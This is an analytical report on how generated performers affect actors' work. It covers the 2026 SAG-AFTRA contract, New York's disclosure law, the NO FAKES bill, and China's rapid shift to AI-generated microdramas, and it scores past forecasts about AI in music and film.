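*SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (Hazelton, 2026) reports that producers agreed that human performers will continue to work under the contract, but on Synthetics they stated only what they "do not intend". Those intentions could change before the contract ends. Some members therefore thought four years was too long a term while AI was moving so fast (Media City Groove, 2026), and others wanted an outright ban. TheWrap's reporter thought no union could have negotiated a ban.

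The union responds that it can take a breach of any of these commitments, including this one, to arbitration. It has argued that the test and the arbitration clause together will limit AI performers to a few edge cases, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. This addresses the worry about wording well, but the union would still have to show that a person would otherwise have played the role, and a producer can claim that it would have cut the character instead.

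The union's forecast of a handful of cases is unusually easy to check because it has an end date, 30 June 2030, and producers must notify the union whenever they plan to use a Synthetic, so the union will have a count. It would help if the union published that count each year and decided now how many cases count as a handful.

### Productions the contract does not reach

The contract binds the producers who sign it, and the union has leverage over them because they need its members. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to take non-union acting jobs, which puts pressure on any producer who wants a known American actor. A company that generates its whole cast doesn't need union members, so the union can't pressure it by withholding their work. This makes productions without human performers the hardest for a performers' union to regulate.

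Coverage can be thin even among signatories, as it is for microdramas, the format in which producers have adopted generated casts fastest. According to the Association of Talent Agents, large studios currently make microdramas under new media terms that leave pay open to negotiation and omit many of the usual conditions. The union may ask for talks once a studio makes these serials on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union may publish recommendations for actors negotiating for themselves.

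The contract does not bind foreign producers who do not sign it. The Chinese studios that make most AI-generated serials have no reason to sign, and neither does a European company whose performers are all generated. The contract could help them, because it raises the cost of synthetic performers for their American competitors. Forecasts about the large American studios therefore need different assumptions about the price of synthetic performers than forecasts about everything people watch on their phones.

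### New York's advertising law

Laws can reach producers whom a union cannot. New York has required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers conspicuously since 9 June 2026. It was the only state with such a law when the law took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*, though California was considering a similar bill. The New York law covers figures created or modified with generative AI or any "software algorithm" to seem like human performers, but not recognisable as a particular person. An advertiser who generates such a figure and hires an actress to voice it must still label the advertisement, though the same figure in a film would not count as a Synthetic.

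New York's law requiring advertisements to label synthetic performers exempts audio advertisements. It also exempts trailers and other publicity for films, series and games if the synthetic performer appears the same way in the work itself. The actors' union was the law's biggest supporter. The American Association of Advertising Agencies objected that the law would burden brands and create "compliance uncertainty" (Huamani, 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*).

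The advertisers were right about the uncertainty. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but legislators did not define what counts as one violation, according to Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026), an alert from a law firm. Suppose a clothing brand publishes 40 unlabelled pictures of AI-generated models, each on ten websites. The brand owes $1,000 if the whole campaign is one violation, $196,000 if each picture counts, and almost $2 million if each placement counts. The penalty applies only if the advertiser actually knows the figure is synthetic. Legislators did not say who enforces the law, although lawyers expect the state attorney general to do so.

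At the end of August the law firm knew of no major court case against the law and no official guidance on it. Advertisers could challenge the law by arguing that the state is forcing them to speak. A challenge could also come from the order against state AI laws that President Trump signed hours after the governor signed this one.

The law requires advertisers to label synthetic performers but not to hire human ones. Its effect on models' work depends on whether shoppers mind the label, and the experiments on labels found that people's stated dislike of AI work poorly predicts what they pay for. The European Union's rules on labelling deepfakes and other generated content, which have applied since 2 August 2026, also do not require anyone to hire human performers.

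### The NO FAKES bill

Federal legislators have focused on copies of real people. The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a property right in their voice and visual likeness and let them sue over unauthorised replicas. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years while the person is alive, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)* (2026).

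The current NO FAKES bill is the fourth version in about three years, counting a 2023 discussion draft, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. On 30 September its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz blocked it, citing free speech and the risk to satire, although he had voted for it in committee, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

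The table compares how each set of rules treats copies and invented performers.

| Rule | Digital replica of a real performer | Invented performer |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television contract, 2026 | Consent and pay | Notice, bargaining and a test of "significant additional value" |
| Commercials contract, 2025 | Consent and 1.5 times the session fee | Terms meant to remove the cost advantage |
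| New York advertising law | No label under this law if the person is recognisable; other state laws protect likenesses | Conspicuous label |
| NO FAKES bill, not in force | Written licence | No restriction |

If Congress passed NO FAKES alone, copying an actor without permission would become riskier, while inventing a synthetic one would cost the same as before. Producers outside the union contracts would have a stronger reason to invent performers. The bill would still help actors whose faces and voices people copy, but they are mostly famous. The extras and catalogue models most exposed to competition from invented performers would gain little.

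### Counting lost work

Contracts and laws show what producers may do and what it costs them, but not how often they do it. The 1.5 session fee is the same however many performances advertisers generated last year, and negotiators may write a rule because a practice is common or because they fear it will become common.

It is hard to measure AI's effect on performers from employment figures because American production has been shrinking for other reasons. On-location filming days in Los Angeles fell from about 36,800 in 2022 to 24,900 in 2023 and 23,500 in 2024, according to FilmLA, the city's film permit office. Almost all of the drop came in 2023, the year of the actors' and writers' strikes. Streaming companies were also cutting their spending, and other states and countries were drawing shoots away with tax breaks. Video models that could generate a usable acted scene arrived after most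 of the decline, so blaming AI for the whole drop since 2022 would greatly overstate its effect.

It helps to split paid work into two parts:

$$\text{paid days} = \text{productions} \times \text{paid days per production}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry goes from 1,000 productions with 500 performer days each to 700 productions with 400 days each. Paid days fall by 220,000, from 500,000 to 280,000. If each production had still used 500 days, the drop in productions would have removed 150,000 days. The other 70,000 come from smaller casts or shorter engagements, and any days lost to generated extras would be among them.

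The calculation narrows down where to look for AI's effect, but even those 70,000 days don't measure it, because producers short of money also write smaller casts. AI could have caused some of the other 150,000 too, if viewers moved to generated serials and studios commissioned fewer filmed ones. It could also have saved some productions that would have been too expensive without it.

Official statistics are too coarse to show whether generated crowds have replaced background actors. The main American survey of employers leaves out the self-employed and counts people on the payroll in a particular pay period, so an extra hired for one day counts the same as an actor who worked throughout. The contributions that producers pay into the union's pension and health plans would be a better source, because they follow performers' earnings. If contributions for background work fell much faster than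 those for speaking work on similar productions, generated crowds would be a likely cause. No public figures on American performers seem detailed enough for that comparison.

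## China's AI-generated microdramas

Chinese microdramas are the clearest case so far of performers losing work to productions made without them. These melodramatic serials tell a story about as long as a feature film in episodes of a minute or two. In early 2026, producers switched most new titles from filming to AI generation within about three months. Officials, data companies and reporters have since published figures on the change, some of which conflict.

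### The boom of 2025

The microdrama market reached 50.4 billion yuan ($7.3 billion) in 2024 and overtook the Chinese box office for the first time, according to *China’s Studios Feel the Pinch as Mini-Drama Producers Pivot to AI* (Ma, 2026). In 2025 it passed 100 billion yuan. A Peking University report, *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告* (张, 蒋 et al., 2026), estimated that the industry directly employed about 690,000 people that year, for a total of 36.85 million workdays. That is about 53 days each, so it can't have been a full-time job for most of them. When an industry like this shrinks, workers get fewer bookings, and few receive redundancy notices that statisticians could count.

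Sixth Tone's *China’s Short-Drama Boom Was Built on Speed. Then AI Got Faster* described short-drama crews in Zhengzhou who routinely worked 14 to 16 hours a day, and actors who carried heart medication on set. One local company, Zhoutu Culture, made as many as 200 titles a month.

Much of the money came from ByteDance, which owns TikTok, Douyin and the microdrama app Hongguo. Hongguo gave producers scripts and guaranteed payments, so a title could cover its costs before anyone had watched it. According to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026), ByteDance spent 2.5 billion yuan on this in 2025, at 200,000 to 350,000 yuan a title. Those amounts appear in an AI-generated summary attached to the article. Sixth Tone confirms the guarantees but not their size.

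### February 2026

Producers were already generating some microdramas with AI in 2025. The Star's *AI rewrites China's drama scene* (2025) reported that *Strange Mirror of Mountains and Seas*, which has lifelike AI characters, had passed 50 million views, and that such productions were causing fears about jobs.

In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video model that could produce polished footage for about 1 yuan a second. That month Hongguo began withdrawing its guaranteed payments from many small and mid-sized live-action projects. Crews had gone home for Chinese New Year in mid-February, and many had no work to come back to. McCarthy and Jiang report in *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene* that Zhuang Wenjie, an actress in the studio town of Hengdian, took a few weeks to realise that the streets were empty because the jobs had gone, and that she left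 in April.

About 122,000 of the 128,000 microdramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, according to China Netcasting Services Association figures cited in *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (闫, 2026). *AI generated over 95% of China's new microdramas in Q1 2026* (Bong, 2026) explains that the association counted a title as AI-generated only if it was made entirely with AI, without cameras or live actors. Filmed dramas with AI effects counted as live-action.

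### The cost gap

Estimates of the cost of a title vary, but every one that covers both methods shows a large gap.

| Source | Filmed title (yuan) | Generated title (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Caixin's AI-generated summary | 300,000 to 400,000 | Under 100,000, sometimes under 20,000 |
| A Xi'an producer, in Ma | Over 400,000 | Just over 100,000 |
| A Beijing producer and Chinese press reports, in Bong | 300,000 to 500,000 for a costume drama | About 100,000 |
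| A production firm, in McCarthy and Jiang | Not given | About 15,000 |

The Xi'an producer had spent more than 300,000 yuan on actors for an 80-episode series. Actors were the largest expense, and generating the footage with AI eliminated it.

The lowest estimate is surprising but plausible. The firm said that five people could make a 120-minute title of ordinary quality in about a week. At 1 yuan a second, 120 minutes of footage costs 7,200 yuan, or 8,000 if one clip in ten is unusable. If each of the five earns 5,000 yuan a month, a week's wages add about 6,000 yuan, for a total of about 14,000, which is close to the firm's figure.

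The cost of footage depends heavily on how many clips are usable. AI studios employ "card-pullers", who run the same prompt repeatedly until a clip is good enough. If a team keeps only one clip in three, the footage alone costs 21,600 yuan. A director told Bong that removing visible flaws can double the computing needed. Low-budget productions can leave more flaws in, partly because a narrow vertical picture mostly shows faces and hides backgrounds that shift between shots.

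The AI producers who replaced film crews soon faced falling prices too. Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student with an AI studio in Jinan, told McCarthy and Jiang that clients once paid 1,000 yuan a minute and now offered as little as 150. A studio in Wuxi is building software that would let each employee make a whole drama alone, according to Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One* (2026).

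### What performers lost

By July 2026, pay had fallen by more than 50% for leading actors and by more than 80% on average for mid-tier ones, and extras were earning less than 100 yuan ($15) a day. These figures come from the state broadcaster CCTV, as reported by Chen (2026) in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters*. It is unclear from them whether pay means daily fees or monthly income. The difference matters because an actor whose daily fee and number of working days both fall by half loses three-quarters of their income.

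Individual accounts mostly match CCTV's report of a decline but differ on its size. Luo Haoyu, a Zhengzhou actor, told Sixth Tone that his monthly income had dropped from about 20,000 yuan to 5,000. A Hengdian actress who uses the stage name Junlin worked seven days in June, down from about 25 a month in the spring. Actors there told McCarthy and Jiang of offers of 300 yuan a day for lead roles that used to pay thousands. But a Chinese newspaper cited by Bong reported that mid-tier fees had halved, a smaller drop than CCTV reported, and background actors at a production centre in Jiangxi province still usually earned 100 to 300 yuan a day, according to China Daily (2026).

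Some actors have taken jobs at theme parks. Luo Xinyuan, 21, came to Hengdian to act in microdramas and now plays a martial arts heroine for tourists there, working nearly 13 hours a day in the high season. She told Chen that she worried less about the next job than she had when she was filming. Others deliver food or sell products on livestreams, where AI copies of hosts are also in use.

A few actors have lost jobs and also had their faces used for AI characters. Fans alerted the actress Yu Shutian to an AI character that looked like her, but she thought the likeness would be nearly impossible to prove and did not sue. She has since started using AI in her own work as a director.

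### How far live-action output fell

A 95% share for AI suggests that filming almost stopped, but the number of filmed titles fell much less than their share did. China's broadcasting regulator said that 430,000 microdramas came out in the first eight months of 2026, 13 times as many as in all of 2025, according to 陈 (2026), in *前8个月上线微短剧43万部 AI剧占比超九成*. So 2025 had about 33,000 titles, or 8,250 a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, 6,000 titles were not AI-generated. If nearly all the 2025 titles were filmed, live-action output fell by about a quarter:

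$$\frac{8{,}250 - 6{,}000}{8{,}250} \approx 27\%$$

The share fell so sharply mainly because producers added 122,000 generated titles to the total. A 27% drop is still serious, but it is much smaller than 95%.

The calculation rests on three assumptions, and changing them can move the answer a long way in either direction.

The first assumption is that nearly all 2025 titles were live-action. Bong reported that AI's share was near zero a year earlier, but *AI漫剧市场发展趋势洞察* (2026), by the data company Endata (艺恩), counted 3,000 new comic-style dramas on Douyin in the first half of 2025. If the year's 33,000 titles included 9,000 of these, there were only 6,000 filmed titles a quarter, and live-action output did not fall.

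The second assumption is that producers released titles evenly through 2025. The market was growing, so they probably released more in the last quarter, which would make the fall larger.

The third is that releases in a quarter reflect filming in that quarter, which is wrong because crews had shot most of the January and February titles before the break. If filmed titles kept coming out at the old rate of 2,750 a month until the end of February, they made up 5,500 of the 6,000, leaving 500 for March, a fall of 82%. If the old rate lasted only until mid-February, the rate over the remaining six weeks was about 55% lower.

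Given that lag, the release data are compatible with estimates of the fall in filming. An executive in Xi'an put the drop at 70% to 80% a month, though only Caixin's AI-generated summary gives the figure. When Ma's colleagues visited a studio base in Xi'an in March, it had two crews, down from the usual seven or eight at busy times. Zhoutu's output fell from as many as 200 titles a month to around 30. A survey that Bong cites found that more than 60% of live-action crews had halted work after the New Year. Reporters tend to visit the places in trouble, so the national fall may have been somewhat smaller.

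Shorter shoots can also reduce performers' working days, even if the number of titles doesn't fall. Li Jun, a director at Zhoutu, told Sixth Tone that she had three days to film a drama that would have taken seven or eight a year earlier. If the whole industry had shortened its shoots as much and also made 27% fewer titles, it would have needed about 71% fewer shooting days.

Later figures are harder to use. The association counted 239,000 titles in the second quarter, including 86,000 live-action ones, which would be ten times the quarterly rate of 2025, at a time when Hengdian's actors were short of work. If AI made up over 90% of titles from January to August, as the regulator claimed, there were at most 43,000 others in those eight months, half the number of live-action titles the association counted in three. The two figures can't both be right if they cover the same things.

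The total is now so large that a small difference in the share means a large difference in the amount of filming, so even a correct share would not settle the question.

| AI share of the 430,000 titles | Other titles a month | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,375 | Up 95% |
| 95% | 2,690 | Down 2% |
| 98% | 1,075 | Down 61% |
| 99% | 540 | Down 80% |

The "over 90%" figure could therefore be true whether filming boomed or collapsed. Crew counts and actors' bookings are better evidence, and they suggest that filming collapsed in the spring.

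### Views, hits and revenue

Most generated titles find few viewers. Huang Qiang, an executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech, said that only about 2,450 of the 490,000 microdramas released in the first nine months of 2026 became hits, according to Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026). That is exactly 0.5%, so Huang may have multiplied a rough rate by the total. DataEye, a research company that tracks the industry, found a similar rate on Douyin. It counted 1,055 titles with more than 100 million views among the 221,900 AI titles added in the first half of the year, according to 中国证券报 (*China Securities Journal*, 2026).

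Several English-language reports seem to rely on the same DataEye count, which covers only Douyin. McCarthy and Jiang cite the company for 220,000 titles and 500 billion views. In ChinaTechNews' *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head* (2026), an AI producer gave 220,000 as the total for all of China, with about 1,000 successes.

Generated drama can succeed commercially with a low hit rate because each title costs little to make. A studio that spends 20,000 yuan a title and has one hit in 200 spends 4 million yuan per hit. At 300,000 yuan a title, a live-action studio would need a hit rate of 7.5% to spend the same per hit. Producers had always released many titles in the hope that one would go viral, and AI reduced the cost of those that didn't.

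The 515.7 billion views in six months average between three and four a day for each of China's roughly 850 million microdrama users, and each view may be one episode of a minute or two. The 1,055 most-viewed titles received at least 105 billion of those views, a fifth of the total.

The best available figure for AI's share of all microdrama viewing is also from DataEye, which found that AI-generated titles had nearly 30% of the 8.67 billion views over the New Year holiday, according to GMT8 Press' *AI reshapes the production mode of short drama* (2026). Most producers had not yet switched to Seedance 2.0, and there seems to be no comparable figure for later months.

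The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* reported that AI-generated titles made up 38% of the top 100 microdramas in January, up from 7% a year earlier. GMT8 Press identifies the list as DataEye's top 100 *anime* dramas. No actor appears on screen in those however they are made, so the rise is evidence about animators' work.

AI's share of revenue is also much lower than its share of titles. The *China Securities Journal* put the AI microdrama market at more than 22 billion yuan from January to May and perhaps 40 billion for the year. *Global Times* gives a forecast of more than 120 billion for all microdramas, so AI's share would be about a third, or about 44% if AI revenue continued at its pace from the first five months.

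Revenue from filmed dramas may have held up much better than actors' pay. The Next Web estimated that AI comic-style dramas were worth 16.8 billion yuan in 2025, which leaves about 83 billion of that year's 100 billion total for everything else. The remainder for 2026 would be 67 to 80 billion, a fall of 4% to 19%. This calculation is rough because it combines forecasts from companies that use different definitions, but it suggests that viewers abandoned human actors much more slowly than producers did. Old filmed titles can keep earning money for a platform while their actors have no new work.

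Viewers' preferences are mixed. An AI title topped Hongguo's rankings on 5 April, but McCarthy and Jiang found live-action dramas in the platform's top ten that summer. A Beijing producer told Bong that her company's AI titles drew slightly larger audiences than its live-action ones, mostly because viewers were curious. Oksana, an actress who has lost most of her work to AI, told reporters she was "obsessed" with AI dramas but that they got tiresome.

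### The partial recovery

Live-action work began to pick up in May. ByteDance pledged 1.5 billion yuan for live-action microdramas, and six large platforms announced at least 6 billion yuan of investment. China News Service reported in *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026) that twice as many live-action titles came out in May as in April. Producers also registered 461 higher-profile projects in the second quarter, 26% more than in the first. Sixth Tone attributed part of the rebound to producers releasing shelved projects, which involved no new filming.

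The government has sided with actors without banning AI-generated dramas. The regulator told platforms to give live-action dramas their own sections, and since 1 September producers have had to label every AI-generated episode. Platforms removed 68,000 microdramas for vulgar, harmful or pirated content, and 陈 reported that over 90% of the content the authorities dealt with came from AI titles.

The new funds favour expensive productions, but most of the lost jobs were on ordinary ones. At 275,000 yuan a title, the middle of Hongguo's old range, 1.5 billion yuan would pay for about 5,500 dramas, compared with 1,500 at a million yuan each. Zhoutu instead makes dramas about rural family quarrels, which can cost less than 50,000 yuan to film. Its founder, Wang Huan, says AI is good at immortals arguing in the sky, but not at people arguing outside a village house. He is wary of the new funds,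 and asked Sixth Tone, "If Hongguo stopped giving you money tomorrow, what would you do?"

Few ordinary actors had benefited from the recovery by July, when CCTV reported the falls in pay. In late November, Oksana still found it very hard to get a role.

### Why it happened so fast

Better models let producers do without actors, but the surge in titles began before Seedance 2.0. DataEye counted more than 10,000 new AI-generated animated microdramas a month from the start of the year, according to a report republished by the World Internet Conference. Seedance 2.0 shifted production toward photorealistic serials, which compete with actors rather than cartoons. More than half of the AI microdramas added to Douyin since March simulated real people, and by June the share was over 70%.

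The end of the guaranteed payments could have caused a large fall in filming even without AI. At 200,000 to 350,000 yuan a title, 2.5 billion yuan would have paid for 7,000 to 12,500 dramas, or 22% to 38% of the 2025 total. That is about the size of the fall in first-quarter releases. The survey of halted crews concluded that AI was "not the direct killer, but the last straw", after a glut of titles and the loss of subsidies. Yin Jiaxuan, an actor who now also works at tourist attractions, blamed shrinking investment and platform policy as well as AI, according to *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (Jiang, 2026).

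However, the two causes are hard to separate, because ByteDance was behind both. It owns the video model, the apps people watch on, and a library of online novels that supplies the scripts. ByteDance may have to guarantee the cost of a filmed drama, but it can earn money from a generated one through both computing and advertising. Caixin's summary gives other motives for the cut, including a higher profit target and an internal finding that the payments were too broad. All of these could be true, but ByteDance also had less reason to keep paying for actors when a cheap substitute was on the way.

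The subsidy cut probably explains why the fall was so sudden, and the cost gap probably explains why it has lasted. If the subsidy cut had been the only cause, the new funds should have brought back most of the ordinary work, but so far they haven't.

Microdrama actors were also easy to replace. Some had millions of followers, and the film star Jet Li has appeared in a microdrama, but most titles reach viewers through a recommendation feed that doesn't depend on a famous name. Generated characters have since gained fans and advertising deals (Li and Li, 2026, *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry*). The actors also had no contract like SAG-AFTRA's that could slow the change. A background actor named Shi told Sixth Tone that a production company vanished owing him 800 yuan, and all he had was the recruiter's nickname on a messaging app.

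### Which conditions hold elsewhere

Producers anywhere can use cheap video models, and Chinese companies are already taking their AI dramas abroad. The *China Securities Journal* reported that spending on TikTok ads for them in North America was 954% higher in May than at the start of the year, but it didn't give the starting amount. Public funding is more specific to China. Shanghai offers microdrama companies help with computing costs and awards of up to 3 million yuan for outstanding titles, including AI-generated ones, under 上海市文化和旅游局's *上海市加快推进人工智能赋能微短剧高质量发展的若干措施*.

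It is rarer for one company to own the video model, run the platform and finance the dramas, as ByteDance does. Google owns both a leading video model and YouTube, but it does not finance most of the drama on YouTube, so it could not cut off a whole industry's funding in a month. Hollywood films are even less comparable, because they depend on stars and the large studios have signed the union's contract.

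American microdramas are a much closer match. They have few stars, their producers compete on price, and the union's terms for them leave pay open to negotiation. ReelShort, one of the largest apps, took in about $400 million in 2024 but was still unprofitable because of its marketing costs, according to The Next Web. A company in that position has a strong incentive to try generated casts, and the actors in its serials would have little more protection than those in Zhengzhou had.

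## Expert surveys and dated industry forecasts

Within about three months, most new Chinese microdramas were being made without human actors. Forecasters who gave dates or probabilities for such changes mostly used timescales of years or decades, and few asked about actors. The largest surveys of AI researchers included questions about songs instead.

### What AI researchers expected of a song

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 replied. Each respondent estimated when AI would reach a few of 32 milestones. Thirty-eight estimated when a system could "compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output it as a complete audio file. Other groups estimated when AI could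 produce a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift, and when it could read a text aloud so well that an expert listener would take it for a voice actor.

Half the respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 25 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The survey's "median" is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%, so it may not match any individual's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

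| Milestone in 2016 | Respondents | Years to an even chance | Implied date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 43 | 9.0 | Mid-2025 | Probably met, at least for short passages |
| Imitate a new song by a given artist | 41 | 10.8 | Early 2027 | Probably met |
| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 38 | 11.4 | Late 2027 | Depends on the reading |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 31 | 43.4 | Late 2059 | Largely met |

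Later surveys repeated the questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that some of the same people, surveyed again in 2019, were more optimistic about a Top 40 song. This is thin evidence, because in one version of the question the group's 2016 answer came from a single person, who had given the song a 10% chance within ten years. AI Impacts, which runs the series, says its 2022 survey drew about 700 people from two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey with 2,778 responses from people who had published at any of six venues, and about 250 estimates for each task. Almost all the questions were the same as before, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

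Respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could create a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. A Top 40 song was not among the tasks they put more than ten years away, so they expected one by 2033 at the latest. Expected dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later.

The predicted date for AI to imitate an artist hardly changed in seven years. Researchers in 2016 thought the ability was almost eleven years away, and researchers in October 2023 thought it could still be five years away. Millions of people had listened to a fake Drake song six months before the later forecast. The forecast was still somewhat defensible, because a person had written and sung the song and AI had only converted the voice.

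### Did the song arrive on time?

A single median forecast cannot be right or wrong, but if a group is well calibrated, about half of its milestones should arrive before their median dates and half after. By that standard, the forecasts about voices and songs look fairly good, if anything a little late. Cloned voices and generated songs fooled most listeners in 2025 tests, but neither test used experts, as the 2016 wording requires, so the evidence shows only that these milestones were probably met.

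The Top 40 forecast is harder to score because "good enough to reach" describes the quality of a song, while a chart also reflects fame, promotion and radio play. AI probably reached that quality in 2024 or 2025, but it has not yet had an actual Top 40 entry. None of the AI acts that topped Billboard's genre charts in 2025 is known to have reached the top 40 of the Hot 100, the main US singles chart. The forecast gives even odds for late 2027, so almost a year remains.

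The wording also leaves open how much a person may contribute, including whether a person may write the lyrics, as Telisha Jones does for Xania Monet. It doesn't specify how many attempts the system gets either. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, or about 33 million a year. If only one in a million were good enough for the Top 40, there would be 33 such songs a year, but they might all go unheard, so a system could have the ability the survey described without ever producing a hit.

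The researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much worse. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers put the date even later, at about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. By October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Part of the difference arises because someone who expects an event in eleven years can be at most eleven years too late. Still, experts' good record on songs and voices doesn't guarantee good forecasts for harder tasks, such as a long acted scene.

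### Ray Kurzweil's virtual artists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose companies made speech recognition software and musical synthesisers, set out predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed his predictions for 2009. Of the first 17 predictions in the section on the arts, he judged 15 correct and two partially correct.

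Of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, the closest to a synthetic performer was "Human musicians routinely jam with cybernetic musicians." He marked it correct, citing software that adds drums and a bass line to a player's melody, the accompaniment built into home keyboards, and the video game *Guitar Hero*. But *Guitar Hero* players press buttons along to recordings of human musicians. Accompaniment software fits the wording, though a reader in 1999 would probably have imagined something more like a bandmate. The prediction also didn't define "routinely," so almost any amount of use would have satisfied it.

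Kurzweil scored his own predictions generously, most clearly the one that music generated from listeners' brainwaves would be a popular genre. He rated it partially correct, although he reported that the technology never went on sale and that the company behind it was inactive. He also counted as separate successes two very similar predictions about people without musical training being able to make music.

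Kurzweil rated 115 of his 147 predictions "entirely correct". IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes another of his self-assessments, 89 out of 108, and calls scoring him "a difficult and contentious exercise". The number of predictions depends on how finely the scorer divides up the book.

Kurzweil made a bolder prediction in the book for 2019, that virtual artists would be emerging in all the arts and taken seriously, usually in association with people or organisations that had helped to train them. Visual art had a good example by then, a portrait made with a neural network that Christie's sold for $432,500 in October 2018. Music had Hatsune Miku, though people wrote her songs note by note. No film had a lead created without a performer that critics took seriously, so "all the arts" was false in 2019. Kurzweil argued that his predictions were for decades, and that one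 that was only a few years off should count as "essentially correct". With that allowance, the AI singers of 2025 might make the prediction correct for music, but it still falls short for acting.

He predicted that in 2029 many leading artists would be machines that did not need human associates. This prediction is much easier to test, and so far there is little sign of it in the charts or cinemas.

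### Gartner's blockbuster

The consultancy Gartner forecast in 2022 that a major blockbuster would be mostly AI-made by the end of the decade. Writing on Gartner's website, Wiles (2023) gave the forecast as a film with 90% of its content generated by AI from text by 2030, up from 0% in 2022. According to The Hindu, Gartner's data book for 2024 gave the date as 2027.

Neither deadline has definitely passed, although "by 2027" could mean before 1 January 2027. *Sanxingdui: Future Past* flopped, and neither it nor *Gods Don't Give Gifts* came from a studio with a blockbuster budget. A studio film due for release in late 2027 would normally be well into production by now, so the earlier deadline looks very unlikely to be met, but there is a real possibility that the later one will be.

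Gartner did not define a blockbuster by budget or ticket sales, and a generated film could have a large budget without high sales, or the reverse. The 90% could refer to running time, shots or the area of the picture. If actors perform in front of a green screen and AI generates everything else in the frame, 90% of the picture might be generated while every performance is human. The forecast coming true would therefore be weak evidence that AI had replaced actors.

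### Joe Russo and Jeffrey Katzenberg

Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame* and sat on the boards of AI companies, said at a film festival in Scotland in April 2023 that AI would be able to make a film in two years. He described a viewer coming home and asking a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring photorealistic avatars of the viewer and Marilyn Monroe. The service would then produce the 90-minute film.

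Russo's forecast failed if it meant that a viewer could get a film without writing, selecting or editing anything. No service could do this in April 2025, and none is known to do it now. If "make a film" only means that AI generated the pictures, the forecast came true early, because a small British team released the animated feature *Where the Robots Grow* in October 2024. People on such teams still write, select and edit, and the performer-free *Sanxingdui* took nearly 100 people more than two years.

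Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks Animation, said at a Bloomberg conference in Singapore in November 2023 that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years. He said he did not think it would take 10% of that three years later. That three-year period ended last month.

Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years, so the forecast's threshold is 250. No generated film is known to have reached the standard of a DreamWorks release with that amount of labour by November 2026, so the forecast was false as most people would read it. *Flow*, a Latvian film about a cat in a flood, may have met that standard within the threshold without generative AI. It won the Oscar for best animated feature in March 2025. A few dozen people made it in about five and a half years with the free software Blender. Forty people working full-time throughout would have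 used 220 artist-years. Whether *Flow* counts depends heavily on what "world-class" means, since it has no dialogue and no human characters, and a talking comedy with a large cast needs far more animation.

Katzenberg's forecast was too cautious for cheap productions. A Chinese firm makes a two-hour serial of ordinary quality with five people in a week, or about a tenth of an artist-year.

Press reports often turned his forecast into a claim that 90% of animation artists would lose their jobs. That would follow only if studios made the same number of films. If each film took a tenth of the labour and studios made five times as many, half the work would remain.

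### CVL Economics' count of disrupted jobs

The consultancy CVL Economics published *Future Unscripted* in January 2024 for a group of artists' organisations that included the Animation Guild. It had surveyed 300 entertainment managers and executives in late 2023, and three-quarters said generative AI had already helped to eliminate, reduce or merge jobs in their part of the business. From their answers, CVL estimated that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including roughly 118,500 in film, television and animation, or just over a fifth of the jobs in those fields.

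CVL's estimate is hard to check because "disrupted" jobs included those that employers would merge or change as well as those they would eliminate, and no official statistic counts merged jobs. American film employment fell after 2022, but AI was far from the only possible cause. Even a loss of exactly 118,500 jobs by this month would not confirm the forecast, because CVL attributed its total to AI.

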